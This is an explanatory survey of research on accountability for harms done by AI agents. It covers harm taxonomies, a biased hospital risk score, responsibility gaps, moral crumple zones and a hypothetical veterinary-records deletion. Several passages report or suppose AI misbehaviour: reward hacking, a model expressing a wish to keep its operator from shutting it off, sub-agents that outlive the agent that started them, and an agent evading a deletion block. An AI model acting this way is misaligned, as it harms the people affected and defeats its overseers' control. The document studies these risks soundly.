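# Accountability research on AI agents: harms, responsibility and traceability

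## What accountability research studies and what AI agents are

Accountability research on AI agents studies who must answer for harm done by software that acts on someone's behalf, and how to establish afterwards what the software did. An AI agent takes a goal, such as "book me a trip to Lisbon", and works through the steps with little supervision. Researchers began writing about the harms of such systems around 2023. Their work extends older research on scoring, ranking and classification software, such as the systems that sort job applicants or pick patients for extra care.

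### The conferences

That older field has two main annual meetings, both small and both dating from 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, holds the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). It also holds the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) jointly with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, calls the ethics conferences the "primary home" of research on fairness, accountability and auditing, though they supplied only 2.5% of the papers.

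The programme chairs of FAccT (2026) reported 985 submissions, 21.3% more than the year before, and accepted 325. The largest group of accepted papers, 115, dealt with evaluation, which includes audits. Another 30 dealt with law and policy, and 30 with philosophical questions. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists all take part, as do company researchers. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) reported that people affiliated with the conference wanted it to be more open about its relationships with industry.

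A field can draw on several disciplines without giving them equal weight. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) read 43 papers from the two conferences and concluded that the papers often prioritized technical precision over social and ethical questions. The sample is small and covers one theme, so it shows a tendency at most.

Accountability research now clearly includes AI agents. The AIES (2026) call for papers lists accountability "across AI value chains", redress after deployment, and ethics and safety in agents. FAccT's call for the same year excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns", a description that might seem to fit some early writing on agents. When Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) brought the subject to FAccT in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, they conceded that the systems they had in mind were not yet in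 widespread public use, but argued that researchers should anticipate harms instead of waiting for them.

### Harm, and a hospital risk score

Accountability research uses "harm" to mean more than malfunction. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. On this definition, a program that meets its specification can still do harm, because the damage depends on who uses it, on whom, and in what institution.

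Researchers reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and identified five types of harm. Representational harm demeans or erases a social group, as when searches for Black-identifying first names brought up more advertisements containing the word "arrest". Allocative harm is the loss of money or opportunity, such as a job or a home. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others, as some speech recognition does. Interpersonal harm occurs when technology damages relations between people, including through harassment. Social-system harm is growing inequality and instability across a society. One system can cause several of these harms at once.

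The classic case of allocative harm is probably a risk score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to some 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores, input data and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fair version by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill there. In the simulation,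 the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race. The bias arose because its makers had trained it to predict next year's medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Black patients generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in the health system. The software therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even when it predicted their costs accurately. Doctors reviewed many of the cases but corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% expected from a random draw among patients with the same scores and 29.2% if patients had been chosen by predicted chronic illness.

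This study was in effect an audit, that is, a structured examination of a system against a stated standard, by its maker or by outsiders. The result depended on the standard. The score passed when measured against cost, because Black and White patients at the same risk level went on to cost roughly the same, but it failed badly when measured against health. Access also mattered. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers usually have to work from outside a proprietary system, where they can document a disparity but only guess at its cause.

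### Accountability and its neighbours

Several parties contributed to that outcome. The manufacturer chose cost as the target, the health system selected patients by the score, and doctors acted on it. Calling one of them accountable is a specific claim, and the field mostly takes its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by the political scientist Mark Bovens. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

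Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He chose the word "consequences" over the narrower "sanctions" because many ombudsmen secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anyone.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) turns the definition into four questions to answer about any system: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For the risk score, "to whom" is already hard to answer. A patient who missed a place could hardly demand an explanation without knowing that a score existed, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that many people do not know such algorithms are in use.

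Moral responsibility differs from accountability in that it concerns whether someone deserves blame, which in the account that Cooper and colleagues use means having caused harm through a faulty action. A person can be morally responsible even if no forum asks them to answer for the harm. Conversely, a company officer may have to answer for harm that somebody else caused, because of the officer's position or because the company can afford to pay. Legal liability is narrower than accountability. A court applies a legal rule and imposes a penalty or orders compensation for a breach. Courts are one forum among many, and Cooper and colleagues list harms, such as manipulation, that the law does not yet clearly recognise.

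Transparency is the concept people most often confuse with accountability. Published information can help a forum hold an organisation to account, but Bovens argues that publishing it is not itself accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. Much of the work on agents proposes ways to make their activity visible, so the distinction matters for judging what those proposals would achieve.

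Some computer scientists use the word "accountability" differently. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) argues that software agents should themselves give accounts and demand them. In its fictional example, a human operator questions rescue robots about a late delivery, learns that they were relying on a two-hour-old map, and tightens the limit on map age. This could well make systems easier to repair. But a robot that receives a new rule has not been penalized, and Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system agentic does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system.

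### How an agent books a trip

Chan and colleagues use "agency" to mean the degree to which a system pursues long-range goals and acts directly on the world without being told how. An AI agent is a system with relatively high agency, which does not imply that it is conscious or has moral status.

Counting agents requires a cut-off, however, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets one with four conditions. The system must do most of a task independently, though it may refer critical decisions to the user. It must reliably make at least three tool calls (requests to outside software) on its own when given only a high-level goal. It must be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and it must adapt to new tasks. These are working thresholds for a survey, and Staufer and colleagues say explicitly that they are not offering a new definition.

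Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot take actions such as making a booking on its own, so it works in a loop with scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly.

Suppose a user types, "Find me a return flight to Lisbon for the March conference and a hotel within walking distance, under €900." The message goes to the deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to the public. The deployer's scaffolding combines the message with its standing instructions, any stored facts about the user (the name on the passport, a preference for aisle seats) and a list of available tools. It sends all of this to the model, which a developer has trained. The developer may be the same company as the deployer or a separate supplier with no prior connection to the user.

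The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here to search for flights to Lisbon on a given date. The scaffolding detects the tool call and passes it to a travel site, whose operator is the tool provider. The site returns a list of flights, the scaffolding adds the list to the text so far, and the model runs again on the longer text. This can repeat dozens of times as the agent compares fares, opens hotel pages and starts over when a flight sells out. If a site has no interface for programs, the agent can operate it through a browser, clicking and typing as a person would. The sequence of steps, tool calls and results is called the agent's trajectory.

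During the loop, the agent also decides matters that the user never mentioned, such as whether to accept a tight connection or a non-refundable fare. Agents differ in how they handle payment. Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for sensitive steps like checkout, whereas Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, proceeds autonomously once the user has started it. After any required approval, the scaffolding submits the card details, and the airline takes the payment and issues a ticket.

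If the ticket turns out to be for the wrong week, each party has only part of the story:

| Party | Part in the booking | What it has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User | Gives the instruction, may approve the payment | A confirmation email and a card statement |
| Developer | Builds the model, the scaffolding or both | The model or the code, perhaps no sight of this booking |
| Deployer | Runs the agent and serves it to the user | The trajectory, if it kept one |
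| Tool provider | Runs the travel site and takes the payment | A request that may look like any customer's browser |

The roles overlap in practice. OpenAI builds the model and scaffolding of ChatGPT Agent and also runs the service. Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, relies on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure the agents they use. Staufer and colleagues observe that in such an arrangement neither the platform nor the business fully controls or sees what the other contributed. In both cases, the companies have little control over the outside tools.

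### Agents at the end of 2026

Agents are now ordinary commercial products. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues identified 30 prominent general-purpose agents, 24 of which had been released or gained major agentic features in the preceding two years. Companies advertised 12 of them for research and summarising, 11 for business workflows, and 7 for operating websites and other software to fill in forms, order goods or make bookings. Agents had also contributed to research in fields from chemistry to computer science. Staufer and colleagues cite a summer 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62% of respondents at 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that such figures are prone to hype and conflicts of interest, and organisations that experiment with agents may not rely on them. Still, agents have become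 considerably more capable and more common since these counts, so the figures are best treated as minimums for December 2026.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The paper by Chan and colleagues is a conceptual argument that reasons from the features of a class of systems, and the incentives to build them, to the harms people should expect. Work of this kind can show that a harm is plausible and where to look for it, but not how often it occurs. Design proposals, such as those for an identifier attached to an agent's requests or a log of its actions, can show that a mechanism is feasible and what it would require. They leave open whether companies would adopt it and whether any forum would act on the records.

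A documentation survey such as the *AI Agent Index* shows what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 companies' entries. They distinguish "none found" from "none", since a company may test its product thoroughly and publish nothing. Usage data are more direct evidence of practice because they record what people do with agents. But the company that holds the data usually decides what to release, and a record of an action does not necessarily include its effect on anyone.

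Audits can establish that a particular system fails a particular standard and, with enough access, why it fails. That finding may no longer hold if the system's version or setting changes. This limitation is more serious for agents than for risk scores, because an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation of the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, for example by varying how independently an agent acts and asking people whom they blame. But people's answers about an invented case may differ from what they, or a court, would do about a real one.

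An incident report can prove that something happened at least once, sometimes in great detail. It can't show how often it happens, because people rarely report the runs in which nothing went wrong. Statutes and judgments show what duties exist and whom a court has held to them, but not how many companies comply. Citation records are the weakest of these sources as evidence of influence, because they show that one group of researchers knew of another's work, but not whether they cited it to agree, to dismiss it or just to be polite.

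## The argument that more agency brings distinct harms

The case for treating AI agents as a separate problem starts from the claim that software that learns can cause harm without a bad instruction or a bug. Chan and colleagues made this argument in 2023, contrary to a common view that designers control what their software does. They argued that someone who trains a system to reach a goal may not know how the system will reach it, and that the system can do damage on the way. They expected such damage to grow with agency, so they had to define what it means to have more agency.

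### Four characteristics and three hiring tools

Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists mean different things by agency. Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics and argued that the more of them a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency it has. They did not try to draw a line between agents and everything else.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions for doing so. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or it predicts far into the future.

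Suppose a company that needs staff can choose between three tools. A keyword filter discards every résumé that lacks certain words. A ranking model, trained on the records of past employees, scores each applicant, and a recruiter reads the list from the top. The third tool, a hypothetical example from *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), is an agent with the standing goal of finding and hiring the people who will contribute most to the company over the long term. It screens résumés, conducts interviews, makes the final decision and analyses how its hires perform.

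| | Keyword filter | Ranking model | Hiring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | None: a person wrote the rule | Some: it learned its own weights, but can only return a score | High: it works out for itself where to look and what to ask |
| Directness of impact | High but narrow: it rejects people and nobody looks | Low if the recruiter reads the whole list, higher if not | High: it deals with candidates and decides |
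| Goal-directedness | None | Some: its makers trained it to predict performance | High: it works towards a measure of long-term contribution |
| Long-term planning | None | Little: it scores each applicant separately | High: each round of hires informs the next |

The filter is more direct than the ranking model even though it is a much cruder program, which is why agency has to be judged by a combination of properties. Chan and colleagues similarly describe factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because they run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. The table also shows that directness depends partly on the people around the program. The doctors who saw the hospital risk scores corrected little of the bias, so a human reviewer may change very little.

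A version of the hiring agent now exists. Andon Labs, a safety startup, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the instruction to open a store and make a profit. The founders told Good Morning America that Luna posted a job listing on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful. Its long-term planning was much weaker. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. A list of characteristics can reflect this unevenness, which a yes-or-no definition of "agent" would miss.

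### Harm that comes late or spreads thin

Chan and colleagues call a harm systemic if it is pervasively embedded in society, and delayed if its cause has no immediate impact. They worry that low-stakes decisions can produce both kinds of harm. Decisions that each look trivial can together be destructive and hard to undo.

Their example is a rent-setting program that, evidence from 2022 suggests, might have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The US Department of Justice later sued its maker, the Texas company RealPage. Prosecutors said the software let landlords compete less and raise prices because it recommended what each should charge using nonpublic data that landlords shared, ProPublica reports. A federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), and the final judgment bars RealPage from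 using such data to help set rents, WSOC-TV reported. Fortune (2025) reports that the nation's largest landlord agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action and $7 million to settle a suit by nine states. A settlement doesn't establish, however, how much of the rise in rents came from the software.

The RealPage case is also an odd example for a paper about agency. The company's program recommended prices and landlords charged them, so the program had low directness. Prosecutors complained about shared data and weak competition among landlords, not about a loss of control over the program. Systemic harm can therefore come from a tool with little agency. The argument also has to show that more agency makes such harm more likely, larger or harder to notice.

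Some social media companies train their recommender systems with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards its actions receive. A system rewarded for the next click has to predict what the user likes now, but one rewarded for clicks over many months can also do well by changing what the user likes. Chan and colleagues cite several studies showing that systems trained on long-term rewards have an incentive to do this. The incentive does not establish that harm occurs, and they acknowledge that the evidence on whether social media worsens polarisation or mental health is mixed.

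I think the hiring agent is the better example of a related notion that Chan, Ezell and colleagues introduce. They call an impact diffuse if it is hard to observe and shows up mainly when many cases are taken together.

Suppose an agent advances 20% of applicants from one group and 16% of equally qualified applicants from another. A company with 50 applicants from each group would see 10 advance from the first and 8 from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 1,000 such companies, the totals would be 10,000 and 8,000, but no single company would see them.

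The agent analyses the performance of the people it hired, but it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. If it wrongly rejects a certain kind of good candidate, there will be nothing in its own records to correct the mistake. Chan, Ezell and colleagues expect problems such as bias to become deeply entrenched in this way before anyone identifies them.

### Harms nobody has listed yet

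Chan and colleagues say that some of the harms they anticipate are still unidentified, and they can describe only the kinds of behaviour that might produce them. The best understood of these behaviours is reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward signal in a way its designers did not foresee. The standard example is a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It left the course and circled indefinitely, earning a high score without finishing the race. The problem can be worse in more capable systems, because they are better at finding such loopholes.

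An employer might reward its hiring agent for choosing people who stay at least two years, as a stand-in for good hires. The agent could then learn to prefer people with few other options. The makers of the hospital risk score also chose a poor stand-in. But unlike the risk score, which could only predict spending, an agent can look for ways to raise its measure.

The other behaviour is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which help a system reach the goal it was given. Money and influence over other people are useful for almost any purpose, so a system might pursue them without being asked. The evidence for this was thin in 2023. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express such goals, including persuading its operator not to shut it off, but they point out that expressing a goal differs from pursuing it. They also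 fear that societies could hand so many decisions to agents that people lose the power to govern themselves.

### Agents that deal with other agents

Chan, Ezell and colleagues argue that interactions between agents could also create risks that no single agent has. Agents can set off feedback loops, as automated trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They can also share weaknesses. If many employers' agents run on the same language model, they may all reject an applicant whom that model misjudges.

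AI already seems to be used on both sides of hiring at several stages. *AI didn't fix hiring. It built a bigger black hole* (Warnock, 2026) describes candidates who use AI to write résumés for advertisements that AI also wrote. Software then screens the résumés, and a bot conducts the interviews. Warnock, who runs a staffing company, cites a survey in which 54% of job seekers had faced an AI-led interview. The survey came from a company in the hiring business, and an interview bot need not be an agent that makes hiring decisions.

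An agent may also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Each sub-agent can malfunction or be attacked, and stopping the original agent may not stop the others. In 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues wrote that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. According to Fortune (2026), each of Andon Labs' businesses now runs on a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that when agents trigger one another, responsibility also spreads across owners, users and designers.

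### What agency adds to older research

Researchers studied automated decision-making for years before they turned to agents. Chan and colleagues concede that such decision-making also often causes diffuse and long-term harm, and they call their work a continuation of that research. They claim that agents differ in two ways: people give an agent a task without saying how to solve it, and the systems they have in mind can make decisions in an open-ended environment over long periods without human intervention. Earlier researchers had not focused on such systems, they say, because the systems were not yet in widespread public use.

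Agents differ from older software more in the range of things they can do than in their lack of explicit instructions. The hospital risk score also had no instructions for weighing one diagnosis against another; it learned that from data, as trained models generally do. But it produced only a number for each patient, while a hiring agent decides where to advertise, what to ask and whom to call back, so an auditor has no single column of outputs to check.

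The point about public use was true in 2023 but no longer is. The long horizon is still a real difference, because each decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one. Chan and colleagues note that analysing one decision is unlikely to explain a whole plan.

Agency therefore probably doesn't create a separate kind of harm. Biased selection, rising rents and market crashes all have precedents in software that few people would call an AI agent. The defensible claim is that familiar harms become larger and harder to trace when software has many possible actions, acts without review and builds on its own earlier decisions. This is hard to test at present because the four characteristics have no units or weights. If one tool acts more directly and another plans further ahead, the 2023 paper offers no way to decide which has more agency. Chan and colleagues called for metrics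 so that researchers could study when agency coincides with observed harm.

### Whether anyone would deploy such systems

The argument also depends on a forecast that more agentic systems will be built and used. Chan and colleagues expected larger models and more data to produce appreciably more agentic systems without a technical breakthrough. Sceptics could object that deployed AI often does not work, which should put buyers off. It breaks in unfamiliar conditions, lacks safety features or is used for impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a person's appearance. Chan and colleagues replied that this barrier was "unfortunately weak" against hype and heavy investment, and that companies had a record of deploying systems that failed and then deploying more.

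"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" (2023) correctly predicted that more agentic systems would be deployed. Its examples included AutoGPT, which chained together calls to a language model, and ACT-1, a system in development that could purportedly find and buy an item online from one command. Commercial browser agents now do this. The paper also described running a business as a task that algorithmic systems could not yet do, but that more agentic ones would be more likely to take on. Anthropic later tried an agent called Claudius in a small shop, where it was good at finding suppliers but missed many lucrative opportunities. Another agent, Luna, has since gone further by opening a public store and hiring its staff. By August 2026 the store had made sales but no profit, so the expectation about running a business has only partly come true.

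The sceptics were right that the systems would often fail, but the systems were deployed anyway, and their failures caused trouble. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors.

Such forecasts also attract the charge of techno-determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own momentum and society has to adapt. If that were true of agents, nobody would be to blame for building them and there would be little point in regulation. Chan and colleagues answer that someone can campaign to ban certain uses and also study how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. Their forecast rests on human motives, including profit, military advantage and scientific prestige, and they say that ceding decisions to machines is not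 inevitable. This answers the charge well, but they admit that research on reducing harm can make deployment look inevitable, and their remedy, careful framing, is modest.

### The dispute over "agent" and "agency"

Other critics object to describing AI as having agency. The website AI Myths argues that this language hides human decisions and labour, and could help companies evade responsibility. It examines a headline announcing that AI can now design cities. Researchers had in fact used machine learning to analyse survey answers about which streets people found beautiful, and then to edit pictures of ugly ones. Mentioning the researchers lets a reader ask whose taste the survey recorded.

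Chan and colleagues strongly agree about these dangers but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who rule out agency in software will not recognise when they are giving up their own. An agent's agency also does not excuse anyone from responsibility, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

The case of Luna's shop gives some support to both sides. News coverage said an AI had fired a worker. But Stan reports that people at Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs was also the worker's legal employer, so the critics' correction is plainly needed here. But by the founders' account, Luna ran the earlier recruitment search and made the offers, so a description that mentioned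 only people would leave out something important.

In *Agents without Agency* (AIES 2025), Timaite and Castelle took the criticism further. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, depending on the observer, the setting and who can be made to answer, rather than a quantity inside a program. Five of the six definitions they compared from 1990s AI research left out accountability. They ask whether users would blame an agent for a failure, or give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, they argue, the system has no agency in the social sense. They suspect that talk of "increasing" agency suits companies that may later want to avoid blame, and they favour licences that would link permission to act with a scheme of accountability.

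Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, reaches a similar position through political philosophy. AI may qualify as an agent if that only requires the ability to act on information, but not if it requires making decisions according to its own desires. Dai proposes treating the ethically significant behaviour of AI as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims decided what to build.

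Much of this disagreement is about the word "agency". The 2023 paper's predictions would stay the same if the word were replaced with "acting on open-ended goals, over long periods, without review". The charge that the word itself shifts blame is more substantial, but it is an empirical claim. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that treating software as human-like could move responsibility away from organisations, but notes that researchers still need controlled, long-term studies of the effects of such framing.

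Timaite and Castelle also predicted, based on their social test, that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent". The prediction is hard to refute by that test, though it looks wrong if judged by the number of products released.

A more practical complaint is that "agent" now covers too much. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, found two papers at the same conference with the word in their titles. One connected language models to make medical decisions, and the other trained agents to play hide and seek. Bent fears that benchmarks will measure different things under one name and that lawmakers will adopt obsolete definitions. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. Systems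 that meet these requirements can then score higher or lower on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy.

Under these requirements, the hiring agent counts as an agent, but the keyword filter and the ranking model do not. Temporal coherence, which means consistent operation over time through memory, also describes Luna's lapse over the attendance policy better than "long-term planning" does. But a standard robot vacuum cleaner also counts as an agent, although it would fail the *AI Agent Index*'s requirement that an agent adapt to new tasks. The right threshold probably depends on whether the purpose is to survey products, compare experiments or write a law. Bent considers the objection that stricter definitions could stifle research, and offers the scheme for people to use if they find it helpful. But *Defining AI Agents* (2026)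 reports that there is still no widely accepted definition of the term.

### How often the harms occur

Even a good definition would not show how common these harms are. To learn whether hiring agents discriminate more than the methods they replace, researchers would need to know how many companies use them, whom they turned away, and how human recruiters or a ranking model would treat similar applicants. One shop in San Francisco cannot provide that evidence. Chan, Ezell and colleagues accept that identifying delayed and diffuse effects may require long-term tracking of how people use agents across many fields. Until such records exist, a few years without reported harm could mean either that agents do no harm or that the harm has not yet surfaced.

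## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

People can agree that a harm occurred but disagree about who is responsible for it. Suppose a chain of veterinary clinics rents an office agent from a software company, which built it on another firm's language model. The clinics connect the agent to their client database and give it permission to delete records. A receptionist types, "Clear out the duplicate client records before Monday's mailing." The agent sends the database to an outside matching service, which compares names and addresses and returns 2,140 likely duplicates. The agent checks a few of them, asks "Remove 2,140 duplicates?" and deletes them all when the receptionist clicks yes.

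About 300 of the deleted records were not duplicates. They belonged to relatives who shared a surname and an address, and they included vaccination dates and drug allergies. The clinics keep backups for seven days, and nobody notices the loss until the tenth day.

| Party | Contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Trained a model that trusted the list after checking a few entries | It sold a general-purpose model and knew nothing of this use |
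| Software company | Designed a confirmation message with a number and no names | The agent asked, and a person agreed |
| Clinics | Allowed permanent deletion and kept backups for a week | They relied on a product sold for office work |
| Receptionist | Clicked yes | Nobody could check 2,140 records before Monday |
| Matching service | Counted relatives at one address as one client | It offered "likely" matches and deleted nothing |

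### Four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that arise when organisations hand important work to computers. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated these barriers for machine learning.

The best-known obstacle to assigning responsibility is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible when many people each contributed a part. The last person to act is often not the one who made the important decision. When a receptionist clicks a button that deletes a record, for example, someone else may have decided months earlier that deletions would be permanent. Nissenbaum observed that no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, that separate groups write separate modules, and that the finished program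 depends on other programs and on hardware. With machine learning, a single component can also have many contributors. A company that builds on a ready-made model relies on the work of everyone who chose its data, designed it and tested it.

Better records could solve the factual part of the problem. Cooper and colleagues call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge". With the full trajectory, the clinics could probably learn within a day that the matching service had supplied a bad list and that the confirmation message showed no names. But the trajectory would not show whether a matching service ought to distinguish relatives, or whether a software company ought to warn buyers about permanent deletion. People have to answer those questions by setting standards for what the parties owe one another.

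Another barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard that is nobody's fault. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because statistical predictions are sometimes wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose makers can describe any mistake as one they expected. If the matching service was advertised as 86% accurate, 300 errors in 2,140 would match the advertised rate. But anyone who knows the error rate can also plan for it. The software company could have made the agent move records to a folder where the clinics could recover them.

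People may also use the computer as a scapegoat. "The AI deleted the records" is true, but saying so can end the inquiry too early. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions.

The remaining barrier, ownership without liability, applies even when the facts are clear. Software companies profit from owning their products while disclaiming responsibility for them, often in terms of service that customers accept with a click. The software company in this case could admit that its confirmation message was careless and still point to a clause limiting damages to one month's fee.

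### The responsibility gap and its critics

Somebody may still be responsible despite these barriers, even if that person is hard to find or sue. In 2004, Andreas Matthias made the more radical claim that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person is fairly answerable for it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes his reason, which is that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions". Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what the machine will do after it has learned.

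The deleted records are a poor example of such a gap, because people controlled the permissions, the wording of the message and the backups. The case would be harder if the clinics had blocked deletion and the agent, still trying to clear the duplicates, had overwritten them with blank entries. Nobody would have chosen or permitted that. But the software company might have known that agents look for ways around obstacles. If so, it would have taken a known kind of risk without knowing what form the damage would take.

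Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argued that the single term covers four different gaps. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for managing crises, sets them out:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody can legitimately be blamed.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot explain the reasons for a decision to others.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens get no explanation from public institutions.
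- **Active responsibility gap:** nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

The active responsibility gap fits the clinics best. Each party could assume that another had checked the list, so nobody checked it. Because this gap arises before the harm occurs, an organisation can close it by making someone responsible for checking the list.

Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that there is a responsibility gap, and Peter Königs (2022) questions whether such gaps are a problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, report that Tigard proposes a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong, instead of a search for someone to blame. They class Königs with the "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

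This reply is fairly persuasive for the lost records. The clinics could rebuild the files, an insurer could pay for the work, and the software company could change the message, all without anyone deciding who was to blame. The reply is less satisfying if a dog dies because a vet no longer had a record of its allergy. The owner may be compensated and still want somebody to admit fault.

John Danaher has argued that responsibility gaps can be desirable. His reason, according to *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), is that they relieve people of the burden of tragic moral choices. That argument might apply to a machine that allocates scarce ventilators, but it is weak here because nobody at the clinics faced a tragic choice.

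In a 2022 FAccT paper, Trystan Goetze accepts that designers are far removed from the effects of their systems, but argues that they are morally entangled with what they build and should take responsibility for it vicariously. A parent does roughly the same when they apologise and pay for a window their child broke, even if they did not foresee it. This gives the software company's engineers a reason to come forward even in the version with the blank entries. The argument is weaker for the model maker's engineers, whose model might serve thousands of products they have never heard of. Goetze is also describing what designers ought to do, and some will refuse.

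### The person nearest the accident

In practice, blame may well fall on the receptionist. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator, despite having had little control over what the system did, can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

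The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone therefore describe opposite problems. Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be held responsible, while Elish worried that people would be too quick to blame someone. Both problems can arise in the same case, because an organisation that cannot easily explain a failure may be tempted to blame the person who gave approval.

A confirmation button makes this easier, because it records a person saying yes. But the receptionist agreed only to remove duplicates, and nobody consented to deleting a real client's file. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* describes this kind of "consent gap" for robots, in which no identifiable consent authorises a robot's specific action. Whether the receptionist was careless depends on what the screen showed, how much time there was and whether refusing was a realistic option. If the message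 had listed the names and shown Ana Ortega beside Luis Ortega on the first page, the receptionist would deserve some of the blame.

### The analogy with a human agent

Lawyers and economists had a theory of delegation long before AI agents existed. In it, a principal gets another person, the agent, to act on their behalf. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies the economics and common law of these relationships to software. Kolt uses the law as a way to think about the problem and does not claim that it directly covers AI agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

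One of several problems the comparison shows at the clinics is information asymmetry, meaning that an agent knows things its principal does not. The receptionist had no good way to judge beforehand whether a general office agent could handle veterinary records, or to check its work afterwards.

Human agents must also stay within their authority. They must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes they must ask. A temporary clerk who noticed that "duplicates" had different first names would probably have checked with the receptionist. The law also restricts delegation. An agent can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. If the matching service counts as a subagent, the office agent should arguably have asked before sending it the whole database.

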